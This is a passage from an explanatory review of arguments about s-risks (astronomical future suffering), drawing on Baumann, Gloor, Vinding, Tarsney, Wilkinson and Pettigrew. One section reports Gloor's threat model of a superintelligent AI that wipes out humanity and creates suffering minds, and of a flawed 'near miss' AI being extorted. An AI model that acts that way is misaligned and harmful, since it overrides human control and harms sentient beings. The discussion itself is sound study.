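Competition could also work against concern for suffering. One of two equally large groups might accept slower growth to spare its digital workers pain. If it grows by 2 percent a year and the other by 3 percent, it will make up about 27 percent of their combined size after a century and less than 1 percent after five centuries. Laws or agreements that bind both groups would prevent this, as would technology that let the first group spare its workers pain without slowing its growth.

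Someone can expect the typical future to be bad and still expect the average future to be good. Lukas Gloor, a researcher on s-risks, guesses that a near-perfect spacefaring future is about 40 times less likely than one with much less happiness. Suppose 40 of 41 equally likely futures each contain 10 more units of suffering than of happiness, and the other contains 1,000 units of happiness. Across all 41, happiness still exceeds suffering by 600 units. A commenter in Baumann's thread reported that most suffering-focused effective altruists he knew accept an argument of this kind, in which a small chance of a vast good dominates on many moral views.

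Bias is hard to correct for here. Very bad futures are depressing to think about, so wishful thinking and optimism bias may lead people to dismiss them or underestimate the danger. But there is pessimism bias too, and Baumann doesn't know whether people overestimate or underestimate the danger overall. Recent good fortune is also weak evidence about the future. If a few enormous catastrophes cause most of the harm in history, as they may with wars, we can infer little about the next decade from several quiet ones.

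### Putting the two routes together

David Althaus, a co-author of the study of public intuitions, suggested two ratios for separating moral from factual disagreement. The N-ratio is the moral weight a person gives to a unit of suffering compared with a unit of happiness. The E-ratio is how many units of happiness she expects the future to contain for each unit of suffering. She would therefore value the future at E − N for each unit of suffering it contains.

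At E = 10, someone with an N-ratio of 1 values the future at 10 − 1 = 9 and considers it good on balance. Someone with an N-ratio of 20 values it at 10 − 20 = −10 and considers it bad, though the two agree about what will happen. If E fell to 0.5, even the first person would consider the future bad.

Baumann warns against using this calculation to choose what to work on, because it only addresses whether the future is worth having. Whether or not we think the future is good, the better choice depends on tractability, meaning how much suffering a little more effort could remove compared with how much happiness it could add. Take someone with an N-ratio of 3 who expects ten units of happiness per unit of suffering, and therefore thinks the future is good. If a year's work could either remove one unit of suffering or add two of happiness, she should remove the suffering, because that is worth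 3 and the added happiness is worth 2. If the same year could add four units of happiness, she should do that instead.

This broadens the empirical route, since it no longer depends on the future being bad overall. But Baumann conceded in the thread that his own factual beliefs, combined with William MacAskill's values, would probably not make s-risks a top priority, though s-risks would still deserve some concern. He guessed that whether people prioritise s-risks depends more on their moral views than on their factual beliefs.

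This concession is significant because the empirical route is meant to reach people who don't give suffering extra weight, yet Baumann himself estimates that his level of pessimism isn't enough to get MacAskill, a leading longtermist, to fully accept the second premise. It may still persuade people who give suffering moderate extra weight, and much worse evidence about the future could persuade MacAskill too. But as things stand, the premise depends mainly on the moral route.

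### What follows for preventing extinction

We can use the same numbers to see when a suffering focus competes with preventing extinction. Suppose the future would contain 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, and survival is almost certain. At N = 3 the future is worth 700, so another percentage point of survival is worth 7, while removing 1 percent of the suffering is worth 3. At N = 5 each is worth 5. Above N = 5, reducing suffering does more good if the two changes are equally hard to achieve, although survival remains good until N reaches 10. So people can think that preventing extinction is not the best use of their time without welcoming extinction.

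Gloor examined the question for people who do give priority to reducing suffering, in a 2018 analysis updated in 2021. Extinction would prevent space settlement and any suffering it would bring, but most disasters would leave survivors. He roughly guesses that 80 to 93 percent of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay space settlement, and infers that preventing all of them would make settlement 10 to 20 percent more likely. That holds only if a catastrophe would otherwise be certain. If the chance of one is 10 percent, preventing it raises the chance of settlement by at most 2 percentage points.

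The survivors might also build a worse civilisation, with harsher values or more dangerous rivalries. Gloor thinks this is more likely than not, though he isn't confident. He tentatively concludes that the added chance of settlement matters more, so preventing these catastrophes probably doesn't reduce s-risks. By his own figures, this is a close call. If 80 percent of catastrophes only cause a delay, preventing one lowers the overall risk as long as the rebuilt civilisation would be more than 25 percent likelier than ours to cause an s-risk. If 93 percent only cause a delay, the rebuilt civilisation would need to be only about 8 percent likelier to cause one.

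He treats AI differently because a superintelligent AI that wiped out humanity could settle space itself. It might create suffering minds whenever they were even slightly useful, for instance as workers or in simulations. An AI that cared about suffering would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid it. Work on alignment could therefore reduce both extinction risk and s-risks.

Alignment also has its own danger, which Gloor calls a near miss. An AI that tried to create as many happy minds as possible, but had a flawed idea of happiness, could fill space with minds that suffer, while an AI with a goal unrelated to human values might have little reason to create minds. A rival could also extort an AI that shared human values by threatening to do what those values condemn. Gloor rates alignment work as roughly neutral or slightly positive for reducing suffering if researchers pay little attention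 to such failures, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. He favours systems that people can still correct, and advises against trying to write a full set of human values into early ones.

Baumann still does not recommend raising the risk of extinction. Few moral views imply that extinction would be good, and most people care about their own survival and that of their families. He thinks morality includes respect for other people's goals as well as concern for their suffering. He also thinks that people who are unsure of their values, or who want others to cooperate with them, should look for projects that people with many different moral views can support.

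Baumann is less persuaded by the argument that we should secure survival now and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. Those descendants could choose well only if careful and compassionate people were in charge, and in that case most of the danger would already have passed. He worries about the futures in which such people have lost control.

Baumann has come to suspect that the choice between extinction risks and s-risks is "perhaps a false dichotomy", and says there are many other ways to improve the long-term future. His idea of success is a society with some moral concern for all sentient beings and stable ways of reaching compromises. His small-scale example is cultured meat, which could spare animals without asking people to give up meat.

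Making the future better if humanity survives is thus a third option, alongside preventing extinction and reducing s-risks. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse pursue it in their 2025 essay series *Better Futures*. Much of this work may overlap with Baumann's, but the aims can differ. In a civilisation where 99 percent of people flourish and 1 percent are in misery, making the 99 percent happier would improve the future without relieving any of the suffering that Baumann prioritises.

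## Third premise: concentrating on the worst outcomes

Someone who accepts the first two premises wants to reduce suffering in the long-term future, but she still has to decide which futures to work on. Baumann explains the choice with a simple model of three futures, adapted from Lukas Gloor. In a suffering-free future, better technology and morals have ended severe suffering. In an ordinary future, there is about as much suffering as now, because factory farms or something like them persist and nobody does enough for wild animals. In an astronomical future, an s-risk has occurred.

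Invented figures can illustrate the simplest argument for focusing on the worst outcomes. Suppose the suffering-free future contains 0 units of suffering, the ordinary future contains 1, and the astronomical future contains 1,000,000. Moving one percentage point of probability from the ordinary future to the suffering-free one reduces expected suffering by 0.01 units (0.01 × 1). Moving the same percentage point from the astronomical future to the ordinary one reduces it by about 10,000 units (0.01 × 999,999).

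The astronomical future is presumably much less likely than the ordinary one, but with these figures the ordinary future could contribute more to expected suffering only if the astronomical one had a probability below one in a million. At one in a thousand, the lowest probability in Baumann's book, the astronomical future contributes 1,000 units and the ordinary future at most 1. Baumann thinks it is hard to argue that s-risks are improbable enough to cancel the difference in scale.

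Differences in tractability could cancel this difference in scale, though. Suppose a year's work could shift one percentage point of probability from the ordinary future to the suffering-free one, but only a millionth of a percentage point from the astronomical future to the ordinary one. Both projects would then prevent about 0.01 units of suffering. Baumann concedes in a footnote that s-risks may be far less tractable than suffering on smaller scales. There is a reason to expect some link between scale and tractability, since a future may contain a great deal of suffering because suffering is hard to prevent there, as it would be under an entrenched dictatorship. However, people who work on s-risks hope to act before the dictatorship takes hold, when preventing it may be no harder than influencing anything else. A millionfold difference in tractability would also be extraordinary.

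The factor of a million is the weaker point. The model has only three futures, with none between an ordinary future and a catastrophe a million times worse, and much of the expected suffering may come from futures between those two.

### How concentrated is future suffering?

In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann replaces the three futures with a range of futures. He ranks them by how much suffering they contain and asks what share of the expected total falls in the worst 1 percent. If the share is over half, for example, we could say that extreme outcomes dominate. He also suggests the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering, and approaches 1 if nearly all of it is in a few futures. He takes 0.75 as a possible threshold for dominance, compared with estimates of 0.61 to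 0.68 for global income.

Baumann prefers to compare the states in which civilisation might eventually settle, including which values are powerful, how far people cooperate and what technology they have. He considers how much suffering we would expect from each state, given everything we are still unsure about. He does not rank possibilities by the amount of suffering that will actually occur, because that amount could vary greatly between them simply because we don't know how big the universe is or whether we live in a simulation, which would tell us little about what to do.

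He finds it plausible that this amount is the product of many independent factors, such as the degree of conflict and the distribution of values. Such a product roughly follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Under that distribution, the share of expected suffering in the worst 1 percent of futures depends only on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The share is Φ(σ − 2.326), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and 2.326 is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top 1 percent of a bell curve begins.

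| σ | Gini coefficient | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% of futures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 75% |

Baumann gives the Gini coefficients for σ = 1 and σ = 2. The other coefficient and all the shares were calculated for this reference from his model. At σ = 2 the two tests give different results, because the Gini coefficient is well above 0.75 but the worst 1 percent of futures contain much less than half of the suffering.

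Baumann doesn't estimate σ, but he doubts that expected suffering varies across these states by more than about six orders of magnitude. If six orders of magnitude cover three standard deviations on either side of the middle, σ is about 2.3 and the worst 1 percent hold about half of the expected suffering. If they cover only two standard deviations on either side, the share is 87 percent. If the range is instead four orders of magnitude across three standard deviations on either side, the share is 21 percent. The share therefore depends on a loose guess about the range, and nobody has good evidence for any particular figure.

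The shares also depend on how many futures count as worst cases. With σ at 2.3, the worst 10 percent of futures account for about 85 percent of the expected suffering. So a person could reject an exclusive focus on the worst 1 percent and still have good reason to ignore most of the milder futures.

Baumann looks for guidance in how people treat other bad things. War casualties appear to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large wars account for much of the harm, so concentrating on preventing the worst wars is at least plausible. People sensibly prepare for severe natural disasters but give little thought to extremes such as an earthquake that kills half the population. Murder is far worse than theft, and police forces spend a large part, but not all, of their budgets on the worst crimes. He concludes that common sense gives moderate support to a focus on extremes.

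The comparison with war may overstate even that. According to *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, the tail of the distribution begins to fall off abruptly once a year's conflict deaths exceed about 0.1 percent of the world's population, or about 8 million people today, so extrapolating from smaller wars would overestimate the likelihood of the largest ones. The same could be true of s-risks, for which there are no data.

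Future suffering may be distributed differently from the harm caused by war and crime. Most futures probably contain almost none of the suffering that is physically possible, which leaves room for some to be vastly worse. Baumann answers that casualties in wars also span many orders of magnitude. Researchers have described specific ways extreme suffering could arise, such as one powerful agent threatening another, but he thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out such threats on a large scale. Present-day suffering doesn't clearly come from one source either. Factory farming is the usual candidate for the largest source, but industrial fishing, insect farming and incidental harm to animals may be comparable. He recommends spending a significant fraction of resources on worst cases and the rest on other outcomes.

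### Why a fat tail need not mean a narrow focus

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Magnus Vinding accepts for the sake of argument that a small share of futures contains most of the suffering, but points out that the worst 1 percent of futures may differ greatly from one another. He compares them to the richest 1 percent of Americans, who owned 35 percent of the country's wealth in 2007 but were around three million people who had made their money in many different industries.

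Word frequencies give a more extreme example. In a standard collection of American English texts, 135 words make up half of the text. That is only 0.27 percent of the vocabulary, but preventing 135 different sources of suffering would still be a broad task.

Broad work can therefore still reduce expected suffering more than work on the largest single source. Suppose that source accounts for 7 percent of expected suffering, and a project aimed at it would reduce it by a tenth. That removes 0.7 percent of the total, while a project that reduced every source by 1 percent would remove 1 percent. Vinding doesn't show that broad projects are this effective, only that a fat tail doesn't rule it out. He suggests that building a movement of people who care about suffering might work this way, and that it would also help us find out which risks are worst. If we pick one scenario now by speculating,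 we will quite likely pick the wrong one.

None of this does much to support trying to turn ordinary futures into suffering-free ones. Vinding agrees that if the distribution has a fat tail, we should pay less attention to futures that contain relatively little suffering. He objects to fixating on a few scenarios, and Baumann largely agrees. In a footnote, Baumann credits Vinding with the point that one can believe the worst outcomes dominate and still prefer robust strategies, because some of those outcomes will be ones nobody has thought of.

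Trying to prevent the worst outcomes can also make them more likely. Suppose a project changes the probability of the astronomical future by a thousandth of a percentage point, which is worth 10 units in the model above. If the project has a 60 percent chance of lowering that probability and a 40 percent chance of raising it, its expected benefit is 6 − 4, or 2 units. If both are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero, however high the stakes.

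The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* adds that humanity could cause s-risks but could also reduce those that alien civilisations might create. A project that made humanity less powerful could therefore prevent some s-risks while leaving nobody to prevent others. The essay tentatively recommends concentrating on improving the quality of our future. Another of the Center's essays is titled "Moral circle expansion might increase future suffering", which suggests that even spreading moral concern to more kinds of beings may be risky. One possible mechanism is extortion, since the more we care about artificial minds, the more an enemy could gain by threatening them.

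Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, leaves out proposals that are likely to backfire by causing great controversy, such as trying to stop technological progress altogether. This avoids some obvious dangers but not the side effects we can't foresee, so the worst-case focus is still subject to the problem of cluelessness.

### Pascal's mugger

Baumann warns that people who take expected values seriously can easily slip into Pascalian reasoning. The term comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal salvation makes belief in God worthwhile. In a modern variant, a stranger asks Pascal for $100 and promises to return tomorrow with an infinite amount of money. If Pascal gives the promise any chance of being true, the expected gain exceeds $100, yet paying seems absurd. Someone who justifies working on s-risks by a minuscule chance of averting a vast catastrophe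 may be making the same mistake.

The Center took up this objection in 2026. *Non-Negligible* accepts that we may have to ignore extremely small probabilities, though any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but argues that s-risks are not that improbable. Besides the many separate pathways to s-risks, it cites familiar causes of suffering. Tyrants have inflicted suffering deliberately, factory farming has caused it as a by-product of other aims, and nature has produced it without any agent. New technology may add new causes, and in a very large population, a disaster that affected only a tiny fraction of individuals could still cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

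This is a good answer to anyone who puts s-risks in the same class as the mugger's promise. But the familiar causes have so far produced suffering only on the scale of the ordinary future, so the case for something a million times worse depends on the forecasts about technology and population. The Center admits that nobody can calculate the probability precisely.

The probability of an s-risk also differs from the probability that a given person will prevent one. If the risk is one in a thousand, a donor might reduce it by one in a trillion. Christian Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, observes that most real cases are like this. A voter, for example, slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning, rather than giving a doomed candidate a tiny chance. A rule of ignoring improbable outcomes therefore doesn't help the critic, since a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe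 is well above most cut-offs and every small reduction in its probability still counts.

A critic who rejects such work as irrational needs a stronger principle: some sure benefit must always be better than a sufficiently small change in probability, no matter what is at stake. Tarsney shows that following this principle can make every possible future worse. Suppose a critic will always accept a 1 percent increase in the chance of something worse in order to remove one unit of suffering for certain. There are 100 equally likely futures, and we offer her 100 trades. Each trade removes one unit of suffering from every future and adds 101 units to one of them, a different one each time. She accepts them all, so each future loses 100 units of suffering and gains 101.

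With a smaller cut-off the series is longer, but the result is the same. Tarsney considers one way to avoid this result: holding that beyond some point additional misery makes no difference to our decisions. If the limit were a trillion people with long, miserable lives, we would have no reason to prefer that outcome to one with a trillion times as many such people. He finds this implausible, and anyone worried about s-risks will object to it more strongly.

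He doesn't conclude that we must always bet on tiny changes in probability. He suggests that people who dislike such bets can have incomplete preferences, which rank neither the sure benefit nor the long shot above the other. On this view, a donor can rationally prefer to fund a clinic, but she can't dismiss s-risk work merely because each contribution is small. That fits Baumann's moderate position fairly well. In *An overview of wagers for reducing future suffering* (2020), he likewise advises against taking such wagers at face value but thinks they justify moderate changes in priorities.

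### When expected values break down

The argument so far assumes that the expected value of the future exists. Wilkinson (2022) doubts this in *The unexpected value of the future*. He imagines that humanity spreads into isolated clusters, each of which may found new clusters or die out. The total value might be positive or negative, and for large totals the probability density falls in proportion to 1/v<sup>1.5</sup>, where v is the size of the total.

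The probability density falls too slowly for the expected value to be finite. To find the expected value, we multiply each v by its probability density, which gives something proportional to 1/√v, and add up the results. Counting totals up to 10,000 gives about 200 in arbitrary units, counting up to a million gives about 2,000, and the sum keeps growing without limit. The negative side grows just as fast, so the expected value would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Even a small credence in this model makes the overall expectation undefined too. If only suffering counts, the expectation is infinite instead, which is no more useful for comparing projects. Baumann's log-normal model avoids the problem because he chose a curve whose expected value is always finite.

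One remedy is to count extreme outcomes at less than their full size. For example, we could take the fourth root of each amount, which is enough to give Wilkinson's model a finite expectation. The fourth root of a million is about 32, so the astronomical future would count as 32 times as bad as the ordinary one instead of a million times. The case for focusing on the worst outcomes would then depend heavily on how likely and how tractable s-risks are.

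Wilkinson prefers a different fix, which is to cut equally probable slices off both ends of the distribution, compare what is left, and then make the slices ever thinner. If good and bad futures aren't perfectly balanced, this method makes even a slight improvement in the odds of a good long-term future infinitely better than any benefit we could give people now. This result won't reassure people who already suspect that expected-value reasoning leads to extreme conclusions.

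In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) changes the weights in the opposite direction. He thinks people may reasonably be averse to risk, and so give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities and good outcomes less. In his example, a long happy future has a probability of one in 100,000, and an equally long miserable one has one in 10 million. The happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad, so it counts for 100 times as much in an ordinary expected value calculation.

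Pettigrew then applies moderate risk aversion, such as that of a birdwatcher who would rather see 36 new species for certain than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. In his formula, the chance of getting at least a given amount of value is raised to the power 1.5. The weight of the happy future falls to 0.00001<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 3 in 100 million. The weight of the miserable one rises to 1 − 0.9999999<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 15 in 100 million, so it now counts nearly five times as much. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so Pettigrew finds that a risk-averse longtermist should hasten it. He stays agnostic on whether to accept this conclusion or reject the assumptions behind it.

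Most of the change comes from giving the good future less weight, so the calculation supports a focus on suffering more than a focus on the worst outcomes. If only suffering counts, the same formula raises the weight of a one-in-a-thousand worst outcome to only 1.5 in a thousand. The grim conclusion also depends on which options are compared. When Pettigrew lets both of his imaginary charities spend some of their money on making good futures more likely than bad ones, the one that prevents extinction soon comes out ahead at this level of risk aversion, though not at somewhat higher levels. The example leaves out the option Baumann prefers, which is to make the miserable future less likely without changing the chance of extinction.

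### Intuitions and biases

An argument with so many tiny probabilities and enormous numbers may seem an unsound basis for action. Baumann takes this reaction seriously and discusses it in terms of cluster thinking, which means weighing many arguments, including weak ones, without letting any single one decide the matter. On this approach, a distaste for speculation and fanatical conclusions counts against the worst-case focus even if nobody can find the flawed step. But Baumann isn't sure that these considerations weigh against the focus overall. Few people apply expected values to moral questions, so it is unsurprising that the results seem strange to them. This explains the strangeness but doesn't show that the results are right, and it will persuade only those who are already confident in the method.

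Some of our intuitions are clearly unreliable here. Because of proportion dominance, people feel that helping 10 out of 10 individuals matters more than helping 10 out of 100. A related bias, scope neglect, is the failure to respond to the size of a problem. Together they make reducing suffering from 10 units to 0 seem more worthwhile than reducing it from 100 to 90, although the benefit is the same. In the three-futures model, ending the ordinary future's single unit of suffering feels like a complete success, while reducing a million units to 999,900 feels like a failure, even though it removes 100 times as much suffering.

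Baumann also suspects that we treat a mere risk of suffering very differently from suffering that actually occurs. He suggests considering the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which very bad outcomes do happen in some branches of reality. Then it would not be enough for things to go well in one branch.

Other biases push people towards the worst-case focus. An illusion of control may lead them to overestimate their influence over distant catastrophes. Belief digitisation, which makes a plausible assumption feel certain, is a particular danger for people who work on detailed scenarios. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40 percent chance that conflict between AI systems is the largest s-risk. If she plans as though this were certain, she will probably be working on the wrong problem. Vinding thinks this bias pulls people towards narrow priorities, and he sees little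 reason to think we overestimate our uncertainty to a similar degree.

### From scenarios to risk factors

Descriptions of individual s-risks tend to be highly speculative, so Baumann looks for something more general to work on. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, he borrows an idea from disaster prevention. Poor governance doesn't cause an earthquake, but it can hamper the response and so increase the damage. Likewise, a risk factor for s-risks is anything that makes them more likely or more severe without being an s-risk itself.

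Working on risk factors answers much of Vinding's criticism, since one factor can affect many scenarios, including some that nobody has imagined. Suppose ten independent catastrophes each have a 1 percent chance of happening, and better political institutions would halve each of those chances. The chance of at least one catastrophe would fall from about 9.6 percent to 4.9 percent. To get the same reduction by working on catastrophes separately, we would have to eliminate about five of the ten, and we would need to know in advance what they were.

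In the 2020 essay, Baumann says reasoning about s-risks is so abstract that we need proxies or risk factors to arrive at "more tangible interventions". We can more easily tell whether a country's institutions have improved than whether the chance of a catastrophe in a thousand years has fallen. But whether better institutions reduce that chance is still a matter of judgement, and the more general a risk factor is, the harder it is to distinguish work on s-risks from ordinary efforts to improve society.
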